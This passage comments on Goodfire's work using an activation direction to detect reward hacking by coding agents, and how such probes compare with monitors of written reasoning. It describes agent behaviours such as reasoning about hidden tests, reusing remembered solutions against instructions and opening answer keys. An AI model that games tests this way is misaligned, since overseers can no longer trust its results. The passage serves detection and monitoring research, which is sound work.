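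These rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a remembered solution against instructions. An agent that reasons about hidden tests may still solve the problem honestly, so separate rates for each kind of behaviour would be useful.

Goodfire computed a direction from two groups of simple artificial coding examples by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The internet passages that activated this direction most strongly were also about gaming a measure. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described a mapping program that cheated by hiding information in its images. This is good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, rather than a quirk of the coding examples.

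In the same passages, the direction was strongly active even though the model was only reading about cheating. A monitor that uses this direction might therefore also flag an agent that finds a flaw in a grader and reports it. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, which makes them useful for choosing which runs to inspect or pause. In many of those runs, an investigator can determine whether the agent cheated by checking what it did, such as whether it opened the answer key.
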